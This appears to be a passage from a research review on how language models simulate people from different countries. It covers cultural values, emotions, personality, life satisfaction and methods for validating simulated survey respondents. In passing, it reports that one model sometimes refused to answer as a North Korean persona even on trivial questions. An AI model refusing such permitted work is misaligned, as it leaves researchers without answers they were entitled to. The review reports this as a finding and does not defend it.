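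Nigeria also best isolates the effect of naming a country, because the language stays the same. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score from 4.17 to 3.77. For the other countries, adding the sentence to a prompt in the local language lowered the score for six and raised it slightly for Germany and Brazil. The largest drops, of about half a point, were for Mexico and China. Much as in the self-concept tasks, language had no consistent effect across models. The local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist.

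### What the survey questions ask

The anchors have a more serious problem. Jeripity Venkata gives the World Values Survey question number for each one, and the survey's master questionnaire lists those questions.

| Dilemmas | Label in the audit | What the question with that number asks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a degree course, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor | Authority | How much confidence people have in the government |
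| A wife's career | Gender roles | How much confidence people have in universities |
| An arranged marriage, an unhappy marriage | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
| An eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Seeing a therapist, missing a religious event for work | Religion | How important religion is in people's lives |

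Only the religion question matches its label. The anchors suggest that the other mismatches are not just misprinted numbers in an otherwise correct analysis. On the "authority" question, China is at the collectivist extreme and Mexico at the individualist one. That makes little sense for attitudes to bosses and doctors, but it fits confidence in government, which surveys find to be very high in China and low in Mexico.

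Japan's anchor for "divorce" is 5.00, the most individualist value possible. In the Japanese data from the World Values Survey (2023), 81 per cent of people said that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing, 17 per cent didn't mind and 2 per cent said it would be good. Japan is therefore extreme on the question with that number, but an average of 5.00 would require every respondent to call it bad. The paper's formula gives about 4.59 for the real answers. The calculation appears to have stretched the scale so that the most extreme country got a 5.

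Correcting this one figure would only shrink Japan's gap from −0.43 to about −0.35. The choice of questions matters more. Four of Japan's ten anchors are 5.00, two for "divorce" and two for religion. No advice can score above 5, so on those four dilemmas the models could only match the anchor or score as too collectivist. Jeripity Venkata repeated the analysis for Japan without the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, but still with both religion anchors, and found a slightly larger gap, −0.48.

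GPT-4o's judgments agreed reasonably well with the pairing of dilemmas and questions, but the model could not have detected the mistake if it was given the audit's labels instead of the survey's wording.

The same survey had better questions. One asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which is almost exactly the dilemma of the eldest child who wants to move abroad. Another asks whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life. Using these questions would not be enough to make the subtraction meaningful, because a 4 from a judge reading advice doesn't mean the same thing as a 4 from a rescaled survey average. A researcher could ask people in each country what advice they would give, have the same judges rate it, and compare those ratings with the ratings of the models' advice.

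The gap of +0.76 is therefore not good evidence that the models are more individualist than their users. The results do show that advice for all ten countries scored at or above the neutral point, and that the models adjusted their advice when the user named a country.

### Is the models' Japan out of date?

Jeripity Venkata thinks that models learned an old stereotype of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan from English-language text, and that the survey shows the modern country. The audit can't establish this because its anchor is built from religion and respect for authority and doesn't measure individualism. For example, a person can be irreligious and dislike authority but still give up a job abroad for her parents.

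Other evidence gives the idea some support. In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4o and three other models choose sides in everyday dilemmas as people from 36 countries. In one, the only way to protect a family with weak immune systems is to take a medicine that makes the user's life miserable. The study used the revised scores, on which Japan and the United States are close together, but the models still gave mostly collectivist answers for Japan and individualist ones for the United States. Most of Luther and Brown's models did the same on the questionnaire.

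The World Values Survey's *9 Distinctive Trends in Japan* (2021) reports that Japanese people have a low sense of duty to provide long-term care for their parents, but that they trust their families and consider them important. The first finding is more relevant to this report than confidence in universities.

Models often portray Japan as more collectivist than its score on the revised index suggests. Calling this portrayal outdated would imply that it was once accurate, but one wave of a survey can't show a change, and Japan was already slightly above the middle of Hofstede's individualism ranking around 1970. The portrayal may always have been exaggerated. Models also don't always produce it. In the 73-country simulation, GPT-4's Japanese persona described itself in less social terms than its American one.

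In the study by Kharchenko and colleagues, the models' answers partly reflected national differences in individualism. The share of individualist answers correlated with the country's score at between 0.18 (Llama 3) and 0.46 (Command R+ and GPT-4o). But the reasons they gave were often caricatures, so an answer that fits a country's score can still come with a nonsensical justification. Command R+ advised a Russian to drink vodka with friends instead of joining American social media, and wrote in a comic accent for a French persona. Llama 3 called people "comrade" and supported its advice with an Armenian proverb that doesn't exist. The prompt told each model to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from the country, which strongly encourages caricature. These are old models, and a plainer prompt might have produced fewer stereotypes.

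### Pride, guilt and the self

Researchers can use emotions to test the theory of independent and interdependent selves without asking anyone to describe themselves. Psychologists call emotions such as friendliness and guilt socially engaging because they tie a person to others, and emotions such as pride and anger disengaging because they set a person apart. According to the theory, people with independent selves should express more disengaging emotions.

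Salvador and colleagues studied 598 people, half European Americans and half Latin Americans. Participants rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the opposite.

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, gave the same survey to six models playing European Americans, Mexicans and Chileans. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o mini, and each answered every question 190 times.

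| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans | More engaging emotions | More engaging emotions (all six) |
| European Americans | More disengaging emotions | More engaging emotions (all six) |
| More expressive overall | Latin Americans | Latin Americans (two models), European Americans (three), no clear difference (one) |

All six models gave the same answer for everyone, which was right for Latin Americans and wrong for European Americans. Their correct answer for Latin Americans is therefore little evidence that they can distinguish the two groups.

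This is a different kind of failure from the ones with Japan or Russia. The American persona expressed warm feelings towards others, whereas the textbook account predicts pride and anger, which would have matched the human data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable to users is part of the reason. That is plausible, because an American persona is probably the closest to the models' ordinary manner, which is friendly. It would be easy to check by giving the survey to the same models before and after that training.

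The models' ratings may understate what they have learned. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues had them choose directly which of two people would be more expressive, four of the six picked the Latin American more often than not. Given a choice between an engaging and a disengaging emotion for the American persona, only Gemini chose the disengaging one more often, 55 per cent of the time. The models did better as Mexicans and Chileans when the prompt was in English instead of Spanish, which is evidence against the idea that prompting in the local language draws out local knowledge.

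Their answers were also too uniform. The researchers measured how evenly each group used the six-point scale with

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of answers at point i. N is 6 if people use all six points equally and 1 if everyone chooses the same one. It was 4.9 for real European Americans and 2.8 for the models' version of them. Higher temperatures made little difference for most models. They made Qwen's answers more varied, but its match with the human pattern got worse.

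The paper's table of emotions lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, the reverse of the text. This is probably a printing error, since the researchers report that their method reproduces the original findings when applied to the human data, but the table needs correcting before anyone reuses it. The models' results for positive emotions don't depend on these two labels, and they are wrong in a similar way. In the human data, Latin Americans preferred friendliness over pride more strongly than European Americans did, while five of the six models showed the opposite.

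### Reasons that read like a textbook

*From Anger to Joy* covers far more countries, with less capable models. It assigned 110 nationalities to three small open models and GPT-4o mini, and asked for the main emotion each persona would feel in each of 7,665 events. The events come from an international survey in which people described times when they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. For a big fight with parents, for example, Gemma answered "anger" as an American and "sadness" as a Zambian.

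For a smaller set of events, the researchers also asked for reasons. One event was a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house. Llama's answer for the Chinese persona was shame, because arguing went against Confucian values of family unity. Its answer for the Indian persona was frustration, with the explanation that heated discussions are common in India because of family expectations, but that keeping the peace matters most there. Its answer for the American persona was anxiety about how the argument might affect the relationship.

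The researchers read the American answer as an example of individual concerns, but worrying about one's marriage is at least as interdependent as citing Confucius. More obviously, the Chinese and Indian personas explain themselves by their culture, while the American persona just describes a feeling. Real people in Chengdu arguing about a kitchen would presumably be thinking about the kitchen, not their culture. Without the references to countries and traditions, readers might not be able to tell which of the three personas was supposed to be the individualist.

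The models' explanations don't prove that the stereotype caused the choice of emotion, because a model can choose an emotion on other grounds and then write an explanation that suits the nationality. But the choices vary by region even when the prompt asks for no explanation. Gemma and GPT-4o mini chose shame more often for people from Asia and the Pacific, and fear and joy more often for Africans. Occasionally a country's name had an effect unrelated to emotions. Llama sometimes refused to answer as a North Korean, even about getting into a crowded bus.

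The survey records which emotion each person felt, so the researchers could check the models' answers for 16 countries. The figures below are the share of events for which the models chose the right emotion from seven options. The last column is calculated from the published results.

| | Joy | Anger | Shame | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| India | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
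| United States | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Sweden | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| China | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Joy is easy to identify because it is the only pleasant emotion on the list. The models did best for Malawi and worst for China, with Sweden second worst, so neither Western nor individualist countries had an advantage. But the events differ between countries, and Malawians may have described theirs more clearly.

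The figures for shame are the most useful for separating stereotype from knowledge. A model that answers "shame" more often for some nationality will catch more of that nationality's real shame, whether or not it can tell which events make people there ashamed. Two of the models associated shame with Asia, but the four together recognized only about a third of the events that had made Chinese people ashamed. Testing whether the word "Chinese" helped at all would require having the models judge the same events as Swedes and with no nationality.

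## Differences between people within a country

Most of the studies so far compared a country's average persona with its average person. Averages are enough to rank countries, but most of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. Averages can't show how many Guatemalans would dislike a slogan, or how often an American is more individualist than a Korean.

### Americans and South Koreans on a ten-item test

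Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, measured the spread of personality scores as well as their averages. In August 2023 they told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to play an adult from the United States or South Korea and fill in the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which has two questions for each of the Big Five traits. They collected 1,000 responses for each combination of model, nationality and questionnaire language (English or Korean), 8,000 in total. They set the temperature to its maximum to make the answers as varied as possible.

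GPT-4's Korean personas, answering in Korean, scored lower on all five traits than its American personas, answering in English. Earlier studies had found differences in the same direction between Korean and American people. The table gives the American lead in points, on a scale from 2 to 14, and as an effect size (d).

| | People, points | GPT-4, points | People, d | GPT-4, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
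| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

GPT-4's personas varied far less than people do. Averaged over the five traits, the American personas had about a third of the human standard deviation and the Korean ones about half. This inflates the effect size, which is the difference between the countries divided by the standard deviation. For conscientiousness, the difference between the American and Korean personas was smaller than the human difference in points, but its effect size was twice as large. For emotional stability, the difference in points was less than half the human one, but the low variation brought the effect size close to the human value.

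The average scores were also too high, by 1.11 points for the American personas and 1.70 for the Korean ones. As a result, the simulated Koreans were more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious than real Americans. Niszczota and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the answers more socially desirable.

GPT-4's answers to related questions were also inconsistent. One question on emotional stability is about being anxious and easily upset, and the other is about being calm. Cronbach's alpha for the pair was 0.73 in the original American study but 0.19 for GPT-4 in English. This means the correlation between the two answers, scored in the same direction, was roughly 0.57 in the American study and 0.10 for GPT-4. Personas that called themselves anxious were almost as likely as the others to call themselves calm. The inventory was designed to be short at the expense of consistency,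 so even people's alphas are as low as 0.40, but GPT-4's were as low as 0.04.

GPT-3.5 did worse. It gave 35 per cent of its Korean answers in the wrong format, its alphas ranged from −0.30 to 0.07, and it did not reproduce all five differences. Yet its averages in English were slightly closer to the human ones than GPT-4's, with a typical error of 1.41 points against 1.65, so a model can come closer on averages even when its simulated people answer less coherently.

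The main comparison changed nationality and language together, which hides how small the effect of nationality was for some traits. When both groups answered in English, the gap in conscientiousness fell from 1.00 point to 0.14, and it was also 0.14 when both answered in Korean. Most of the original gap therefore came from the language of the questionnaire. The human gaps used for comparison are also uncertain. Openness has the largest human gap in the table, at 0.99 standard deviations, but the gap is 0.08 on a 120-item questionnaire that Niszczota and colleagues cite.

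These models are now outdated, but newer ones still produce too little variety in their answers. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) had six models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. Among people at the same income level, the standard deviation of the predictions was 24 per cent smaller than that of the real answers for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 59 per cent smaller for Claude Sonnet 5 and 60 per cent smaller for GPT-5.6 Luna.

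Simulated answers can also lose more variation for some countries than for others. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), they kept 70 to 87 per cent of the spread in human answers for WEIRD countries but only 11 to 60 per cent for others. A researcher using them to compare a WEIRD country with a non-WEIRD one might conclude that people in the second nearly all think alike.

### Right averages, wrong spread

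A small example shows how much this can distort results. Suppose researchers measure an individualist attitude on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is 55 in country A and 45 in country B, and answers in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. A simulation gets both averages exactly right but has a standard deviation of 8, the same 60 per cent loss as GPT-5.6 Luna's.

| | People | Simulated people |
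|---|---|---|
| Averages in A and B | 55 and 45 | 55 and 45 |
| Effect size (d) | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Chance that a random person from A scores higher than one from B | 64% | 81% |
| Share above 50 in A and B | 60% and 40% | 73% and 27% |
| Share above 70 in A | 22.7% | 3.0% |
| Share above 70 in B | 10.6% | 0.1% |

The simulated effect size is two and a half times too large, so the two populations seem to overlap much less than they do. The error is larger for groups far from the average. A company using the simulation to estimate the number of strongly individualist customers, those scoring above 70, would expect about 900 per million adults in country B, but the real number is about 106,000. Comparing national averages would not reveal these errors, because the simulation matches those averages exactly.

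Multiplying every deviation from the average by 2.5 would correct the spread in the example, but only because the human standard deviation is known. A researcher who samples agents' scores around a national Hofstede score has the same problem, because the researcher has to assume the spread.

### Personas built from real people's values

The prompts in the US–Korea simulation contained nothing to distinguish one American from another. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (May 2026) gives each persona the values of one real respondent to the World Values Survey (WVS).

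The values come from the ten indicators behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, as listed in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, materialist priorities, and the independence people want children to learn.

1. For each possible answer to each question, a language model writes one sentence beginning with "You". The researchers tell it to avoid suggesting anything broader, so that a sentence about opposing homosexuality doesn't turn the persona into a conservative on every subject. Sentences written without this precaution led to larger errors.
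2. To simulate Moldova, the researchers draw real Moldovan respondents and combine each one's sentences into a persona.
3. They put a new survey question to the model as that persona and record the probability it gives to every possible answer.
4. They average these probabilities over all the personas. If three personas choose "very important" with probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 per cent, the estimate for the country is 50 per cent.

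Sampling real respondents to build personas preserves the combinations of values that occur in the country. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* instead created a persona for each of 93,312 possible combinations. This set is useful for testing how a model handles unusual people, but it doesn't represent any country's population.

The researchers compared value personas with three simpler prompts: a typical human, a typical person from the named country, and a persona with demographic details. They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 on the United Kingdom and nine countries at the edges of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Value personas had the smallest errors for most combinations of model and country. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana, while the simpler prompts already did relatively well for the United Kingdom. The researchers report the errors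 only in charts, so the size of the improvement is less clear than its direction. Adding the country's name to a value persona helped only a little, which suggests that the values already gave the model much of the information it would have inferred from the name.

None of the 35 test questions was used to build the personas, so the model never receives the answer it has to predict. But about a quarter are closely related to questions that were. The personas include the importance of God, and the test asks about the importance of religion, attendance at services, confidence in churches and whether someone is religious. The personas also include views on abortion, and the test asks about divorce and suicide. This overlap makes the task easier, but it can't explain the whole result, because value personas did better than the country's name on most questions. The personas and the human benchmark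 come from the same national surveys, so the test doesn't use new samples.

Value personas require individual survey answers from the country, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Errors fell quickly over the first few personas, so a small survey might be enough. But a researcher who can survey a sample of people in Suriname can usually add the question she wants answered to that survey. Value personas make more sense for estimating how respondents to an old survey would have answered new questions.

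Their answers varied more than those from country prompts but still much less than people's. The researchers therefore widened the distributions afterwards. Raising the temperature does this, but it also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. They added a second factor to hold the average still:

new probability of answer k ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's original probability for answer k, rₖ is that answer's number on the scale, T sets how much to widen the distribution, and β is set to keep the average the same. Suppose a model gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 4, 32 and 64 per cent, for an average of 2.6. Widening alone, with T = 2, changes the probabilities to 13, 36 and 51 per cent and lowers the average to 2.38. Including the second factor makes them 6, 28 and 66 per cent and returns the average to 2.6.

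After this correction, the distributions were much closer to the human ones. The researchers chose T for each question using human answers to the other questions, so this step needs survey data too. The correction can't identify which people give the extreme answers, so a marketer might get the right size for a segment but still not know who belongs to it.

### Errors that remain with detailed profiles

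Giving models more information about each person does not remove their errors. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, up to 46 facts about each of 64,000 people, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. The models used these facts, which included income, health, religion and confidence in the police, to predict how satisfied each person was with their life.

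The models' predictions of life satisfaction were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while an ordinary linear regression was off by 1.37. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other respondents' life satisfaction ratings, which the models never received. The prompt also used a scale from 0 to 10, while the survey's scale starts at 1, which may have slightly increased the models' errors. All the methods, especially the language models, were least accurate for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, so a government using these predictions would have the most trouble identifying the people in greatest need of help.

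The models also understated differences between countries, even though each profile named the country. After adjustment for personal circumstances, average life satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the American level. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were more satisfied than Americans in similar circumstances, but the models rated them as almost no more satisfied, or even less satisfied. The textbook account of self-concept also fails most clearly in Latin America, so any test of national personas should include the region.

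*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found similar flattening for everyday norms. Across 150 scenarios, four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. On Hofstede's questionnaire, however, GPT-5 exaggerated the gaps between Americans and Asians, so no single correction factor can fix both errors.

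Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the models rely too much on associations between words. For example, the models exaggerated the effect of education on life satisfaction, and public discussion treats education as a route to a good life. To test this idea, they gave models invented research in which one imaginary experience, such as hearing unicorn voices, raised life satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, lowered it. They then asked about other experiences whose wording fell between those two. In three of the four models, predicted satisfaction changed smoothly with how similar the wording was to each of the original experiences.

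Claude had overestimated life satisfaction in four sub-Saharan countries, so the researchers added a sentence telling it that averages there are usually lower than elsewhere. Its predictions for those countries improved, but its errors for Latin America also changed, even though the sentence didn't mention that region.

### Why the answers are too narrow

Some narrowing is what any good guesser would produce. Powdthavee asked each model for the answer a person "would most likely" give. People with identical profiles still differ, and a best guess leaves that difference out. If a profile explains a share R² of the variation in human answers, perfect best guesses have a standard deviation of

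R × the human standard deviation.

With an R² of 0.36, the guesses would have only 60 per cent of the human spread, even if the model used all the predictive information in the profile. Regression also produced too little spread in Powdthavee's study, for the same reason. A set of best guesses varies less than the population, so narrow predictions don't by themselves show that a model is stereotyping.

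The same reasoning may explain why the answers in the US–Korea simulation fit together poorly. If the prompt says only "an adult from South Korea", the model's best guess is the same every time. Most of the remaining variation comes from random word choice, which does not systematically make an anxious persona less calm.

Life satisfaction varies more among people who are poor, unemployed or less educated, and all six models in Powdthavee's study reproduced this pattern. In the lowest income group, the standard deviation was 45 per cent above the overall level among real people and 58 per cent above it in Claude Sonnet 5's predictions. Removing income from the profiles hardly changed Claude's pattern, so other facts, such as employment and material hardship, must have been enough to produce it. Simulated people may therefore help researchers find the groups whose members differ most, even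 if the size of the differences is wrong.

Post-training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers they prefer, is another likely cause. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, using everyday dilemmas based on Hofstede's dimensions. Each dilemma had two reasonable options, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. When they trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out.

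This training can turn a mild preference into near-unanimity. In a standard form of it, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by exp(βΔ), where Δ is that answer's advantage in reward and β is how heavily the training weights reward. Suppose a model originally gives the individualist answer 60 per cent of the time, Δ is 0.5 and β is 6. The odds of that answer rise from 1.5 to about 30, so the model now gives it 97 per cent of the time.

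The second finding of Dierking and colleagues matters more for personas. As training continued, the models got worse at taking the other side even when the prompt told them to. Usually they could no longer recognize which option matched the requested view. A little more training on recognizing the two sides restored Llama's ability to follow such instructions, raising its success rate from near zero to over 90 per cent, and the model mostly kept its trained preference.

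Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, whereas commercial models learn from many signals at once. Their experiment establishes a mechanism but doesn't show how much of the narrowness in current models it explains. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* adds some evidence from ordinary alignment training, which widened the gap in spread between WEIRD and other countries in a 70-billion-parameter model. A family of smaller Qwen models had only a small gap at every stage, so the effect isn't universal.

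### Checking simulated people against real ones

Researchers often show that a model matches people on some questions, then use it in place of people on related ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that this approach can suggest ideas but can't confirm a hypothesis. A model could replace people outright only if it had not trained on the questions and its errors were unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying.

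The second requirement is harder to meet, because small errors can greatly distort results if they differ between groups. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, yet an analysis using them was off by about 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. The US–Korea simulation has the same problem, since GPT-4 inflated Korean scores more than American ones, which cut the average gap between the countries from 1.27 points to 0.69.

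A convincing validation of national personas would therefore need more than a correlation between averages.

- Researchers should decide which countries and questions they want to draw conclusions about, then collect human answers for a random selection of them. They can use part of the data to improve the prompt but must keep the rest for the test. Answers to new questions, collected after the model's training data ends, are best.
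- They should report errors separately for each country and group, and compare the spread, the share of extreme answers and the correlations between answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research in which neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the WVS.
- Some of the test cases should be ones where people don't differ. In a replication of 156 experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. For self-concept, the similar collectivism scores of Americans and Japanese people would make a good test.
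- The questionnaire has to work the same way in each language. When *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had the same simulated respondents answer in Lithuanian and English, their answers differed by an average of 0.26 points per question.
- A simple statistical method should be part of the comparison. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* also cites a study in which a standard statistical model of correlated answers, with no language model at all, did as well as the best simulated respondents.

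Hullman and colleagues point out that many published psychology findings come from small samples and fail to replicate, so a model's results can be correct even when they differ from a study's.

For confirming a hypothesis, they recommend combining simulated answers with human ones. One such method estimates a population average as

human average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for a larger group).

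The larger group must come from the same population, and λ depends on how well the model predicts people. Suppose 200 Guatemalans take the Twenty Statements Test (TST) and 40 per cent of their statements are social. The model predicts 52 per cent from their profiles and 50 per cent from the profiles of 5,000 other Guatemalans. With λ = 1, the estimate is 40 − (52 − 50) = 38 per cent. The model's overestimate of 12 points cancels out, leaving only the difference between its two predictions, which indicates that these 200 people are probably a little more social than Guatemalans in general.

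The gains have been modest so far. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones helped at most as much as adding 1,275 more human decisions. At that rate, the 200 Guatemalans would be as informative as about 226.

Hullman and colleagues see less risk in using simulated people to prepare a study, for example to find a task that participants might misunderstand. But the simulation shouldn't determine how many people to recruit. In the example of countries A and B, if the effect size were 1.25, as simulated, about a dozen people per country would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Because the real effect size is 0.5, the same chance requires 64 people per country, and a dozen would give only about a one in five chance.
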